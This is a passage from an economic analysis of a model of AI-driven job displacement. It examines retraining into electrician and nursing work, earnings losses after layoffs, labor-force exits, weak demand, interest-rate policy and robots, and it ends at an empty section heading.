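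In the extreme scenario, nurses face the same conditions as all other cognitive workers, so hospitals post no nursing jobs in months with layoffs. Real hospitals would probably keep hiring. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects jobs for healthcare practitioners to grow by 8 percent between 2025 and 2035, the second-fastest growth among 22 occupational groups. Anthropic may well be right that nursing would have room for newcomers, but its model cannot represent that.

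Putting all healthcare practitioners in the other group would hardly change how many people have to move. They hold 9.8 million jobs, about 6 percent of all jobs in the government's employer survey. If AI affected the same fraction of the remaining cognitive work, 14.2 percent of the labor force would have to change groups, compared with 14.1 percent in the paper's version. This rough calculation applies the paper's formula to the government's job counts. AI would free less labor because the exposed group would be smaller, but a larger share of that labor would have to change groups. The jobs people could move to would be quite different, though, because they would include the healthcare jobs.

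### What it takes to become an electrician

Electricians held 821,000 jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' career profile *Electricians*. Most learn the trade in a four- or five-year apprenticeship. Each year typically includes 2,000 hours of paid, supervised work, plus classes in subjects such as electrical theory and the building code. Most states require electricians to pass a test and hold a license. People with electrical experience from the military or the construction industry may qualify for a shorter apprenticeship, but few coders or call center agents have such experience.

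An apprenticeship takes longer than the three and a half years that the scenario covers, so even a displaced worker who started one on the first day would still be an apprentice at the end. Most of the displacement comes in 2028 and 2029, so most people who took this route would qualify between 2032 and 2034.

Long training doesn't by itself produce unemployment. Apprentices have a paid job from the first day, and the official survey counts them as employed. The model would too, but it would assign them the same pay and output as everyone else in the group. Real apprentices earn less than trained electricians and need supervision, so they would relieve a shortage of electricians only gradually.

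A displaced coder would first have to find an employer offering an apprenticeship. Experienced electricians supervise apprentices, so a contractor who is short of electricians is also short of people to train new ones. In the extreme scenario, employers advertise half of their missing positions every month. This is more plausible for restaurants and warehouses than for a trade in which each newcomer needs years of supervised work.

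Pay would attract some displaced workers and put off others. In May 2025, the median electrician earned $63,190 a year. Customer service representatives earned $46,590 on average, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), and the median software developer earned $65.38 an hour, or about $136,000 for a full year. A call center agent who qualified as an electrician would earn about a third more, while a developer would earn less than half as much.

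The model misses this difference because both groups start with the same wage. By 2030 in the extreme scenario, other occupations pay about 50 percent more than cognitive ones, so everyone who crosses gets a large raise. Applying the scenario's pay changes to today's actual pay gives a different result for developers. A trained electrician would earn about 30 percent less than a developer who had kept a job, but about twice as much as a customer service representative. Former developers who had lost their jobs might still take the work, but they would have more reason to hold out for something closer to their old pay. (These comparisons are calculations from the Bureau's and the paper's figures.)

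The work itself would also rule some people out. Electricians stand and kneel for long periods, work in cramped spaces and at heights, and may have to lift components weighing up to 50 pounds. They must also be able to tell wires apart by color.

### What it takes to become a nurse

Nursing is a much larger occupation, with about 3.4 million jobs. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Registered Nurses*, bachelor's and associate's degrees in nursing both typically take four years. Hospitals and medical centers also run diploma programs that take two to three years, but these are far less common. All these programs include supervised work with patients. Graduates must then pass an exam and get a state license.

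A developer may have a faster route into nursing than a call center agent. Universities offer accelerated nursing programs, commonly lasting one to two years, for people who already have a bachelor's degree in another field. A developer who lost a job in 2027 could become a nurse this way by 2030, but someone without a degree who enrolled in a four-year program after mid-2026 could not finish by then.

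Nursing also pays better than electrical work. The median registered nurse earned $97,550 in May 2025, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics data cited by Becker's Hospital Review. That is about 28 percent less than the median software developer earns and roughly twice what a customer service representative earns.

| | Electricians | Registered nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in 2025 | 821,000 | about 3.4 million |
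| Expected openings per year, 2025–35 | 72,700 | 180,800 |
| Openings that are new jobs, per year | about 7,600 | about 19,500 |
| Median pay, May 2025 | $63,190 | $97,550 |
| Usual training | 4- or 5-year paid apprenticeship | 4-year degree, or less for graduates in other fields |
| License | in most states | in every state |

The number of openings for nurses comes from Wagedex, a website that republishes the Bureau's projections. In both occupations, about nine in ten openings arise because people retire, change occupation or leave work for other reasons.

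Nursing schools would need more teachers before they could train many more nurses. The American Association of Colleges of Nursing's *Nursing Workforce Fact Sheet* reports that demand for nurses with master's and doctoral degrees, including for teaching, far exceeds the supply. In 2024, 17.4 percent of registered nurses had a master's as their highest nursing qualification and 2.7 percent had a doctorate. The shortage is harder to fix because nurses who go into teaching often take a pay cut. The roughly 78,000 nursing instructors at colleges earned $86,410 on average in May 2025, about 15 percent less than the average registered nurse.

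Nursing students would affect the unemployment rate differently from apprentices. A former coder who studied full time and wasn't looking for a job would drop out of the official labor force. If a million displaced workers went back to school in this way, the unemployment rate would fall by about half a percentage point, even though none of them had found a job. In the model, all jobless people keep searching, so it leaves out this kind of retraining.

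### Demand for electricians from data centers

AI may itself create work for electricians. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the growing use of AI, and the data centers it needs, to raise demand for electricity. Power companies would then have to upgrade the grid, and electricians would install and connect the new equipment. The Bureau projects that the number of electricians will grow 9 percent between 2025 and 2035, compared with 3 percent for all occupations.

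That is fast growth, but the trade is fairly small, so it amounts to 75,900 additional electricians over ten years. Other jobs linked to the expansion of AI are also few. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects utilities to grow faster than any other major sector but to add only 58,800 jobs. It expects solar panel installers and wind turbine technicians, two of the five fastest-growing occupations, to add fewer than 15,000 jobs between them.

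Some estimates of the demand are much higher. *Electrician Career Guide 2026*, from a website that promotes trade schools, cites Fortune for the claim that AI-related demand alone requires more than 300,000 new electricians. The guide also puts electrical work at 45 to 70 percent of the cost of building a data center. The website has an interest in attracting students, and the guide doesn't explain how anyone arrived at the 300,000 figure. If the number were right, the trade would have to grow by more than a third. Even then, the new electricians would equal only a little over 1 percent of the 24 million people who would have to change groups in the extreme scenario.

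The model does not include this source of jobs. Capital grows greatly in the extreme scenario, but building it creates no particular demand for electricians or other construction workers. Anthropic says several reviewers wanted it to state more clearly that the model leaves out the extra demand from building data centers. This omission makes the scenario somewhat too pessimistic for electricians, at least while construction continues.

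### Whether there is room for 24 million people

The 24 million people who would have to move in the extreme scenario are nearly six times as many as all the electricians and registered nurses now working. If displaced workers filled every projected opening in both occupations for three and a half years, about 890,000 of them would find a job there. That is under 4 percent of the total, and it would leave no openings for the young people who normally enter these occupations. In the substantial scenario, where 4.9 million people have to move, the same openings would be enough for 18 percent. (These shares, and the calculations for electricians below, are not in the paper.)

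A fairer test is whether electricians could take their share of workers, since nobody at Anthropic has suggested that these two occupations could take everyone. The extreme scenario's target for the other occupations as a whole is a rise of 39 percent. For electricians, that would mean about 320,000 more workers, over four times the growth that the Bureau expects in ten years. Contractors would also have to replace the roughly 65,000 electricians who leave the trade each year, so they would need about 156,000 new electricians a year in total, more than twice the projected number of openings.

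But the other occupations fall well short of that target by 2030. If the number of electricians grew by 14 percent, as employment in the group does, contractors would need about 98,000 newcomers a year, a third more than the projected openings. They might manage that if the hiring were spread evenly over the period, but much of it would have to happen in 2028 and 2029. The growth the scenario shows is therefore demanding for a skilled trade, though not absurd.

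Most jobs in the other group are much easier to enter. Home health and personal care aides are the largest occupation in the country, with 4.3 million jobs, and another 3.9 million people serve fast food or work at food counters. These jobs require little training. According to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026), the Bureau expects the economy to add 847,300 home health and personal care aides between 2025 and 2035, about one seventh of all new jobs.

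Training time is therefore a poor explanation for slow movement into the group as a whole. Pay is a more likely obstacle for these jobs. Both occupations pay less on average than customer service work, and fast food and counter workers earn $32,150 a year. A former office worker could start such a job within weeks but may not want it until savings or unemployment benefits run out. For millions of the available jobs, the barrier would be reluctance to accept a much lower income, rather than the skills and licenses that the examples of electrician and nurse suggest. If pay in these jobs rose by a third, as in the extreme scenario, more people would presumably accept them, but job search in the model doesn't respond to pay.

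The total number of jobs is also a difficulty. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the whole economy to add 5.9 million jobs in ten years. In the extreme scenario, the other occupations alone take on about 8 million more workers in three and a half years, and employers want to hire many more. The Bureau's projections can't show whether that is possible, because they assume technology advances at its historical pace. The Bureau warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress becomes much faster.

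For the same reason, the projections are not evidence against the scenario, but they do show which way employment is already moving. The Bureau expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs by 2035, partly because of AI, and sales jobs to fall by 1.4 percent. Both declines are consistent with the model's direction. But the Bureau expects computer and mathematical jobs, the family that includes coders, to grow by 7.3 percent. Of the explorer's two examples of displaced workers, only the call center agent belongs to a family the Bureau expects to shrink.

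### Evidence on retraining

Some of the best evidence on moves like these comes from the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main federal law that pays for job training. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) examines training under the act and its predecessor between 2012 and 2023. The trainees resemble the explorer's call center agent more than its coder. Their most common previous AI-exposed jobs included customer service representative, cashier and office clerk, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). Nursing degrees were a popular form of training.

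The researchers compared each trainee with a similar person from an equally exposed occupation who had received only help with job search. They followed about 108,000 periods of training, with earnings for three quarters before and three quarters after each one. Who gets training is partly a matter of chance because caseworkers help decide, but this was not a randomized experiment. Trainees could still have differed from the comparison group in ways the data do not capture, such as motivation.

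After training, workers from occupations highly exposed to AI earned about $1,470 more per quarter than a comparison group. That is a gain of roughly 15 percent, since a typical trainee had earned around $10,000 a quarter. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained more. People who aimed for another job highly exposed to AI gained only about $1,040, 29 percent less than those who pursued more general skills. Dollar amounts are in 2010 prices.

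Hyman and colleagues later extended the data to 2024 and revised their results. In the new version, the gain for workers from highly exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24. They attribute this mainly to moves into less exposed occupations, the kind of move the explorer describes. In the first version, they linked the high recent gains to a shortage of workers, which may have led employers to consider people they would otherwise have passed over. Employers outside cognitive work are desperately short of staff in the extreme scenario, so training for those jobs could raise earnings there too.

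The study cannot show whether training gets people back to work, which is what matters for the unemployment rate. The researchers included only people who had earnings in all six quarters, which leaves out anyone who trained and then found no job. Most trainees also had modest incomes, so a course that raises a former cashier's pay might not raise the pay of a software developer who used to earn $136,000.

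A second study of the same federal program is less encouraging. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, analyzed more than 23 million participation records from 2017 to 2023. It found that the program rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation, and that many participants returned to their old field. Participants who did well mostly did so through higher pay. Some of that gain may have been a natural recovery, since people often enter such programs just after their earnings drop.

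The two studies differ partly because they cover different people. Hyman and colleagues counted only about 1.7 million periods of training over twelve years, so most of the 23 million records must be for people who received other help, such as advice on finding a job. The DeepMind study also measured how routine a job's tasks are, which differs from exposure to current AI. It seems that training can help people leave exposed work, but that most people who use the federal program don't leave it. Returning to the old field would also be much harder in the extreme scenario, where employers stop advertising cognitive jobs.

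The program is also tiny compared with the scenario. It has provided about 140,000 periods of training a year. At that rate, roughly half a million people could train between mid-2026 and 2030, or 2 percent of the 24 million who would have to move. Colleges and employers also train people, but the gap gives an idea of how far public programs would have to expand. (This comparison is a calculation from the study's totals.)

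### Which workers could adapt

In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) built an index of how well people in each of 300 occupations could cope with losing their jobs. It accounts for savings, age, local job opportunities and range of skills. They then compared the index with each occupation's exposure to AI.

The most exposed quarter of the workforce contains 34.7 million people. Of these, 23.9 million, or 69 percent, are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. Another 3.3 million combine high exposure with low capacity, mostly in clerical and administrative support jobs. An earlier version of *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* put this vulnerable group at 6.1 million. *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a summary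 of that version, reported that 86 percent of the group were women. The revision nearly halved the estimate, which shows how much it depends on the choice of occupations and method, but in both versions the most vulnerable workers are concentrated in office work.

The index measures people's resources compared with those of other workers, and its results seem to support more optimism about coders than about call center agents. It doesn't measure whether people would move into manual or care work, or whether employers there would hire them. Savings and a wide range of skills also help less when employers are cutting cognitive jobs throughout the country, because it is harder to find a similar job or a city with more openings.

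The survey data behind the search discount even suggest the opposite ranking for the move the model requires. Sales and office workers have fewer resources to fall back on, but those who find a job move into other occupations nearly three times as often as managers and professionals do, perhaps because they can't afford to wait or have less pay to lose. A former call center agent might therefore find work in the other group sooner than a former software developer, but suffer more during the search.

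## Comparing the model with what displaced workers have gone through

In the model, a displaced worker's losses end as soon as they find a new job. Korinek and colleagues assume that everyone who moves into the other occupations immediately earns that group's full wage, with no deduction for lost seniority or skills the new job doesn't use. In the extreme scenario, this wage is 33.6 percent above the no-AI path, so an accountant who loses a job and becomes a driver gets a large raise. In past decades, people who lost their jobs earned much less, on average, for years afterward.

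The model also assumes that every jobless person keeps looking for work and that everyone who changes group goes through unemployment. Both assumptions make its unemployment rate too high.

### Earnings after a layoff

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) compared 9,568 long-serving Pennsylvania workers who left their employers between 1980 and 1986 with 14,028 who stayed. Some of those who left had probably quit or been poor performers, so the researchers looked separately at people whose firms had shrunk by more than 30 percent. Six years after leaving, those workers earned 25 percent less than they would have if they had kept their jobs. Their earnings had begun to fall about three years before they left, as temporary layoffs became more common.

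About a fifth of the long-serving workers who left never earned wages in Pennsylvania again, because they retired, moved away, became self-employed or stayed unemployed, and the study leaves them out. Its 25 percent loss therefore comes mostly from lower earnings among people who found work, so it is a fairly direct test of the model's assumption about pay.

Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, covered the whole country with Social Security records for 1974–2008. They followed men aged 50 or younger who had spent at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees and lost that job in a mass layoff. Over the next 20 years, these men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings if national unemployment was below 6 percent when it happened, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. (These totals discount later losses by 5 percent a year.)

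Huckfeldt (2021), in *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*, distinguished people who returned to their old occupation from people who changed it. The data cover 1968–97 and come from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running household survey.

| Who lost their jobs | Loss of earnings at first | Loss later |
|---|---|---|
| Long-serving workers in Pennsylvania (Jacobson and colleagues) | more than 50% | 25% after six years |
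| Men displaced in good times (Davis and von Wachter) | 25% | about 10% after 10 to 20 years |
| Men displaced in recessions (Davis and von Wachter) | 39% | 15–20% after 10 to 20 years |
| People who returned to their old occupation (Huckfeldt) | 21% | none after a few years |
| People who changed occupation (Huckfeldt) | 42% | about 10% after ten years |

Most of the displacement in the extreme scenario happens in 2028 and 2029, and unemployment averages about 10 percent in 2029. In Davis and von Wachter's data, the earnings loss in the third year rises from 18 to 26 percent when unemployment rises from 5 to 9 percent. Extending that trend to 10 percent unemployment gives a loss of about 28 percent. Few employers were hiring in past recessions, but in the scenario employers in the other occupations are very short of staff and keep raising pay, so the workers they hire would probably lose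 less than 28 percent.

If newcomers earned 25 percent less than the going wage in their new group, they would earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, so the large raise would disappear. Only about 5 percent of the labor force has changed groups by 2030, so total labor income would be just a little under 2 percent lower, but that would turn the scenario's gain of 0.5 percent into a loss of about 1 percent. These rough calculations from the paper's results assume that everyone else's pay stays the same.

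Economists have long known about this weakness. Davis and von Wachter compared the earnings losses they had measured with those in standard models of unemployment, which are of the same type as the scenarios' model. Losses in the basic versions were about a tenth as large as the real ones, and those in a more elaborate version were less than a quarter as large. Making wages rigid helped the models explain swings in unemployment but brought the losses no closer to the data. A model of this kind can therefore give a realistic unemployment rate and still badly understate how much people lose when they lose their jobs.

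### Why changing occupation costs so much

Korinek and colleagues cite several of these studies when they discuss how fast pay adjusts. They note that the losses fall mainly on people who change occupation, as everyone who leaves the cognitive group does.

Huckfeldt also examined 24,920 people in a supplement to the Current Population Survey who had lost full-time jobs and found new ones. Around half or more had changed occupation, depending on how finely one divides occupations. Those who moved to a lower-paying occupation earned about 13 percent less than similar people who returned to their old one. Those who moved to a higher-paying occupation did no worse than people who returned.

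The long-term loss therefore depends on how well the new occupation pays compared with the old one. A software developer who becomes an electrician moves to a lower-paid occupation, but a call center agent who becomes an electrician moves to a higher-paid one and might avoid most of the loss. If pay in the other occupations rose by a third, some moves that now lead to lower-paid work would lead to work that pays about the same.

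Huckfeldt argues that employers become choosier about who they hire for skilled jobs in a recession, so some people look for less skilled work instead. People displaced in recessions were two to four percentage points more likely to change occupation, and moves to lower-paying work accounted for the whole increase. Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers, by contrast, found that unemployed people in general change occupation less often in recessions. Huckfeldt's sample includes only people who had lost full-time jobs involuntarily and had found full-time work again, which may explain the difference.

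New technology can make old skills less valuable even when the occupation survives. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, measured changing skill requirements in nearly all online job advertisements and attributed 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. When jobs in a worker's old occupation begin to require new skills, people who lack them move to lower-paying occupations that use the skills they have. According to Stone Centre's *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, the result comes from people leaving the occupations most exposed to new technology.

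The workers Braxton and Taska studied could in principle have learned the new skills and returned to their old occupations. In the extreme scenario, cognitive employers advertise no jobs in months with layoffs, so retraining for the old occupation would not help. More people would have to accept lower-paid work than in the period they studied.

Some of the loss comes from leaving a particular employer. Jacobson and colleagues found that displaced manufacturing workers in Pennsylvania lost 38 percent of their earnings if they left manufacturing, and still lost 20 percent if they found a job in their old industry. Huckfeldt, by contrast, found that people who returned to their old occupation recovered fully. The results may differ partly because Jacobson and colleagues studied people with at least six years at one firm during a severe regional slump. A long-serving office manager who had to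 become a driver could lose earnings both from leaving the employer and from changing occupation.

The assumption of full pay on the first day therefore understates workers' losses. It hardly affects the model's unemployment rate, because job search in the model doesn't depend on pay. In reality, people offered much less than they used to earn might keep looking for longer, so this assumption is more likely to make the 17.9 percent rate too low than too high.

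### People who stop looking for work

In the model, AI never reduces the size of the labor force. This does not fit well with the paper's list of parameters, in which 11 of every 100 workers quit in a normal year, with 6 moving between occupations and 5 leaving the labor force. In the equations, all 11 become unemployed and look for work.

The rise of Chinese imports is a useful comparison because it permanently reduced demand for many American workers. In *Trade Adjustment*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2013) traced individual workers' earnings from 1992 to 2007. People who had worked in the manufacturing industries that later faced the fastest import growth earned less in total over those years. They were also more likely to leave the labor force and to receive public disability benefits.

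*The China shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2016) found that unemployment stayed high and labor force participation stayed low for at least a decade in areas where industries exposed to Chinese import competition were concentrated. People who left the labor force weren't counted as unemployed, but much of the job loss still showed up in the unemployment rate.

The disappearance of routine jobs may be a closer parallel to AI, since many of those jobs are office work. Korinek and colleagues cite a study of it by Guido Matias Cortes, Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu, along with the research on Chinese imports. Korinek and colleagues accept that much of the past adjustment came from people entering and leaving the labor force, but the model does not include these movements.

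When people give up looking for work, the unemployment rate falls although nobody has found a job. In the extreme scenario, the number without work would probably rise. People who have stopped looking don't fill openings in other occupations. They also no longer count as cognitive workers in the model's pay rule, so cognitive pay would fall less and employers would keep fewer people. Their leaving would barely help those still searching, because openings are already plentiful.

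Many displaced workers remained without work after the financial crisis. Davis and von Wachter report that only 49 percent of the long-serving workers who lost their jobs in 2007–09 were employed in January 2010. The rest were looking for work or had stopped looking. In the extreme scenario, a displaced worker's chance of finding a job is at most 3 percent a month, and at that rate it takes about two years to reach an even chance of having found one. The crisis lasted long enough to produce roughly similar joblessness, though many of the workers it displaced could hope to return to their old occupations.

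Some people never return to steady work after losing a job. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan, 2009) notes that displaced workers tend to retire earlier and be employed less. The study matched the work histories of Pennsylvania men from the 1970s and 1980s to death records up to 2006, and found that displaced men can also have higher death rates.

High pay could draw other people into the labor force, such as retired electricians or parents at home. They would fill some of the openings in other occupations, leaving fewer for displaced cognitive workers. Still, past evidence points mainly toward people leaving the labor force. Ignoring these exits makes the scenario's unemployment rate too high and its count of people without work too low, so it understates workers' losses.

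### Changing occupation without being unemployed

Many people go straight from one job to the next. Haltiwanger, McEntarfer and Staiger describe a labor market in which millions of workers change jobs every month and those who move directly generally earn more afterward. Losing a job, by contrast, leads to lasting earnings losses. The model leaves out direct moves and includes only the slow and costly route of losing a job and then finding another.

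Employed cognitive workers in the extreme scenario would have good reason to leave early, since the other occupations pay about 50 percent more by 2030. They would face the same disadvantage as any outsider, but there are nearly five times as many of them as there are unemployed cognitive workers. Suppose they searched outside their field only a tenth as hard as unemployed people do. At the start of 2030, about 0.12 percent of the labor force would then move directly each month, in addition to the 0.27 percent whom employers hire from among the unemployed cognitive workers. (These figures come from the paper's equations and the earlier reconstruction of that month.)

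Each direct move would also tend to prevent a layoff, since every analyst who leaves to become a driver allows a colleague to stay.

Occupations can also shrink through retirement. If careers last about 40 years, roughly one worker in 40 retires each year. At that rate, cognitive workers equal to about 5 percent of the labor force would retire between mid-2026 and 2030. Employers could leave their positions empty, and the young people who would have filled them could go into construction, transport or care work.

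In the substantial scenario, AI displaces 2.5 percent of workers over the same period. If about half of those young people chose other work, the whole shift could happen without anyone changing occupation in mid-career. That would not be possible in the extreme scenario, where 7 percent of the labor force would have to move in 2029 alone, while retirements would free cognitive jobs equal to only about 1.5 percent of the labor force. These comparisons are also rough calculations that do not appear in the paper.

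In the model, young people don't respond to cuts in cognitive jobs when they choose a career. The model divides new workers among the employed groups and the unemployed in proportion to each group's current size. In January 2030, nearly half of new workers join the employed cognitive workers, while cognitive employers are cutting jobs. In reality, young people could respond, but only after a delay, because someone who finishes a four-year degree in 2029 probably chose it in 2025.

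The number of people who move between occupations is also much larger than the resulting change in the occupations' sizes. If 100 office clerks become drivers and 95 drivers become office clerks, 195 people have changed occupation, but there are only five more drivers. Economists call the 195 the gross flow and the five the net flow. Korinek and colleagues cite Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers, and a 2012 paper by Laura Pilossoph, for the finding that gross flows have historically been far larger than net flows.

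Large gross flows make it easier for an occupation to shrink. In the example, if no drivers became clerks, there would be 100 more drivers, even if no more clerks than before became drivers. In the model, about 0.06 percent of the labor force moves in each direction between cognitive work and other occupations every month in normal times. If the flow into cognitive work stopped and the flow out continued at its normal rate, the other occupations would gain 2.7 percent of the labor force in three and a half years. That is roughly the whole shift in the substantial scenario and about a fifth of the shift in the extreme one.

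The model includes the part of this turnover that passes through unemployment but leaves out direct moves from one job to another. Korinek and colleagues explain that they focus on scenarios in which displaced workers have to go through unemployment. That assumption is reasonable for the extreme scenario, in which employers cut jobs much faster than people leave voluntarily. It is harder to justify for the substantial scenario, where there are no layoffs and where direct moves and retirements could remove much of the rise in cognitive unemployment. The assumption makes the unemployment rate too high in both scenarios and exaggerates workers' losses, since people who move directly usually avoid a pay cut.

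### What following individual workers would add

Anthropic reports that economists who read the draft pointed out that the model does not follow individual workers, so it gives only a very coarse picture of what displacement costs. The company accepts many of the reviewers' criticisms as limitations of the current version and plans to address many of them. Korinek and colleagues write that later versions may distinguish workers by skill and length of service, regions by their industries, demographic groups by how easily they can move or retrain, and firms by how readily they adopt AI.

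The size of workers' earnings losses would probably depend heavily on their length of service. In the research that Davis and von Wachter review, losses rise with time spent in a job, industry or occupation, although people with less than three years in a job also lose earnings. The evidence on age is less clear. Older workers tend to lose more at first, but younger workers' losses can last for 20 years. The 1993 version of the Pennsylvania study by Jacobson and colleagues found that losses depended only slightly on age and sex.

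In the Pennsylvania data, workers' losses also varied by region. Unemployment averaged 13.5 percent in Pittsburgh in 1982 and 1983, compared with 8.5 percent in Philadelphia. Displaced workers from the Pittsburgh area lost about $700 more per quarter in the long run, even after the researchers accounted for their former industry. The model has one national labor market, so an unemployed analyst's chance of finding a construction job doesn't depend on how much construction there is in their city.

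Technology can hurt experienced workers even when their occupation is growing. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks and linked the results to workers' earnings. Labor-saving technology reduced earnings growth for all kinds of workers. Technology that complements labor mainly hurt older and highly paid workers, although it increased the occupation's employment and total pay. The second case would appear as a gain in a model that tracks only group averages, even though some workers were worse off.

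Autor and colleagues found that high-wage workers exposed to competition from Chinese imports often changed employers but lost little in earnings, unlike low-wage workers. Many cognitive workers resemble the high-wage group, but those high-wage workers could find other employers who still wanted them. In the extreme scenario, few cognitive workers could do so, and those with the most valuable office skills could have the most to lose.

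## Allowing for weak demand, robots and government action

In the extreme scenario, the economy sells everything it can produce, no matter how many people have lost their pay. Korinek and colleagues leave out weak demand, recessions, financial crises, capable robots and government responses. Weak demand or a financial crisis would push unemployment above 11.9 percent, while data center construction and well-chosen government programs would reduce it. Robots would make it harder for displaced workers to find jobs, though the effect might be small at first.

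### How layoffs could spread

A laid-off accountant eats out less and puts off home repairs, so a restaurant and a builder take in less money. In the model, businesses lower their prices until they sell as much as before. Real businesses change prices slowly, and many would cut hours or staff instead. The people they let go would then spend less too.

Weak demand would probably hurt cognitive workers first, because their employers already have more staff than they want. In the model, demand for cognitive workers at a given wage changes in proportion to total output. If sales in January 2030 fell 5 percent short of what the economy could produce, employers would want to cut cognitive jobs equal to another 2.3 percent of the labor force, and unemployment would rise to about 14 percent.

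The other occupations have more protection. Their employers lack almost a fifth of the workers they would want at the common wage, so weaker demand would first remove openings that nobody was filling. In the substantial scenario, that shortage is only about 3 percent. A recession like that of 2007–09, when US output fell by around 4 percent, could eliminate it, and builders and restaurants would then start laying people off. The substantial scenario's unemployment rate of 4.6 percent is therefore quite vulnerable to a fall in spending. (These are rough calculations from the paper's equations and results.)

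It is less clear that spending would fall. Total labor income in the extreme scenario is almost the same as without AI, because raises in other occupations offset what cognitive workers lose. But those raises depend on strong demand for builders, drivers and cooks. All the extra output becomes income for the owners of capital, who tend to spend a smaller share of their income than workers do. Businesses could not sell a third more goods and services unless these owners spent or invested most of that extra income.

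Companies might keep automating even if they foresaw this problem. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a group of competing firms that sell to one another's workers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the savings on labor, but all the firms share the loss of that worker's spending. In one example, AI costs 30 percent of a worker's wage, workers spend half their income on the firms' products, and displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay. Each replacement then saves the firm 70 percent of a wage and reduces the group's sales by 35 percent of a wage. With many competitors, nearly all of the lost sales fall on other firms, so each firm ignores them, and together the firms automate twice as much as would maximize their combined profit.

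The basic version of this model holds wages fixed and assumes that owners spend nothing on the firms' products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the problem remains when either assumption is relaxed. But the problem arises only if much of the lost pay isn't replaced. In the extreme scenario, other workers' raises replace it, at least while demand holds up.

### Investment and interest rates

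Building the equipment for AI adds demand. FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Says AI Investment Pushes Up Prices* describes a speech in which Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said companies had announced more than $1.5 trillion in data center plans and spent only a small part of it. The announced total is about 5 percent of one year's US GDP, enough to support construction jobs for some time.

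The extreme scenario requires much more investment. By 2030, the capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. If capital wears out at 6 percent a year, a rate assumed here because it gives a realistic capital stock, the difference is worth roughly $60 trillion. The country would have to invest an extra amount equal to about half its GDP every year for three and a half years. Spending on that scale would rule out weak demand and probably cause severe shortages and inflation. It is also hard to believe that the country could find the money, equipment and workers so quickly. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explicitly model saving decisions.

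If demand did weaken, the Fed could lower interest rates, which makes it cheaper to borrow for houses, cars and equipment. That could prevent many of the layoffs caused by falling sales. It would do much less for people AI had displaced, because the extra spending would mostly add openings in occupations that already fill only about a sixth of their openings. Cook described this problem in a February speech (Federal Reserve, 2026). She warned that rising unemployment during a productivity boom may not mean the economy has spare capacity, so the usual remedies could raise inflation without curing unemployment. She suggested that education and workforce programs might work better.

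*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a study of how rapid AI adoption could destabilize the economy, takes a similar view. In its account, lower interest rates are necessary to keep credit flowing and limit financial damage, but they can't restore labor's share of income or create new tasks for people.

The Fed might also have less room to cut rates than in past downturns. According to Fortune (2026), Barr, another Fed governor, said an AI boom would increase demand for capital and so push up the neutral interest rate, which neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. International Business Times' *Fed Officials Consider Bigger December Rate Hike* (2026) reported that by November 2026, Fed officials expected further rate increases and two had raised the possibility of a half-point rise. If AI investment kept inflation high while layoffs were rising, the Fed would have to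 choose which problem to fight.

Governments can aim their spending more precisely. Unemployment benefits go to people who have just lost their pay and will spend most of what they receive. A rough calculation from the paper's results suggests that replacing half the lost pay of the additional unemployed people in the extreme scenario would cost about 2 percent of GDP. The payments would support sales at restaurants and shops but would not by themselves create cognitive jobs.

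### A recession or financial crisis

A recession could coincide with any of the three scenarios, including the mildest. If AI proved less useful than investors expect, they could stop funding data centers and share prices could fall. Fed Chair Kevin Warsh has named job losses and falling stock valuations as possible outcomes of AI, according to International Business Times' *AI Could Boost US Economy Or Cost Americans Jobs* (2026). The modest scenario's 3.9 percent unemployment rate leaves out the effects of such a downturn, so it is not a forecast of what would happen if AI fell short of investors' expectations.

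In the extreme scenario, a financial crisis could also interrupt the spread of AI, because companies would find it harder to pay for computing capacity. Fewer people would then lose their jobs to automation, but more would lose them to falling sales. The second effect would probably be larger for a year or two, because past financial crises have destroyed jobs quickly.

### Robots

The model does not include robots that can drive, build or cook. Such robots would reduce the need for people in the occupations where displaced cognitive workers are supposed to find jobs.

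Extending the paper's formula for target employment gives a rough estimate of the effect of robots, assuming that they take over work entirely and no new tasks replace it. If robots did 10 percent of the work in the other occupations, the additional workers employers wanted there would fall from 14 to about 11.5 percent of the labor force. At a little over 30 percent, employers in those occupations would want no more workers than they already have in January 2030. At 45 percent, they would want no more than they did before AI.

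At first, robots would mostly do work that employers could not find people to do. This would reduce the number of openings, but displaced workers' chances of finding work would fall only slightly, because there are several openings for every effective job seeker. Once robots had eliminated the shortage, further automation would put drivers and builders out of work too. Former office workers would then compete with experienced people for a shrinking number of jobs. The model's eventual return to about 4 percent unemployment would also be harder to defend, because it depends on people finding work that machines have not taken over.

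### What it would cost to compensate cognitive workers

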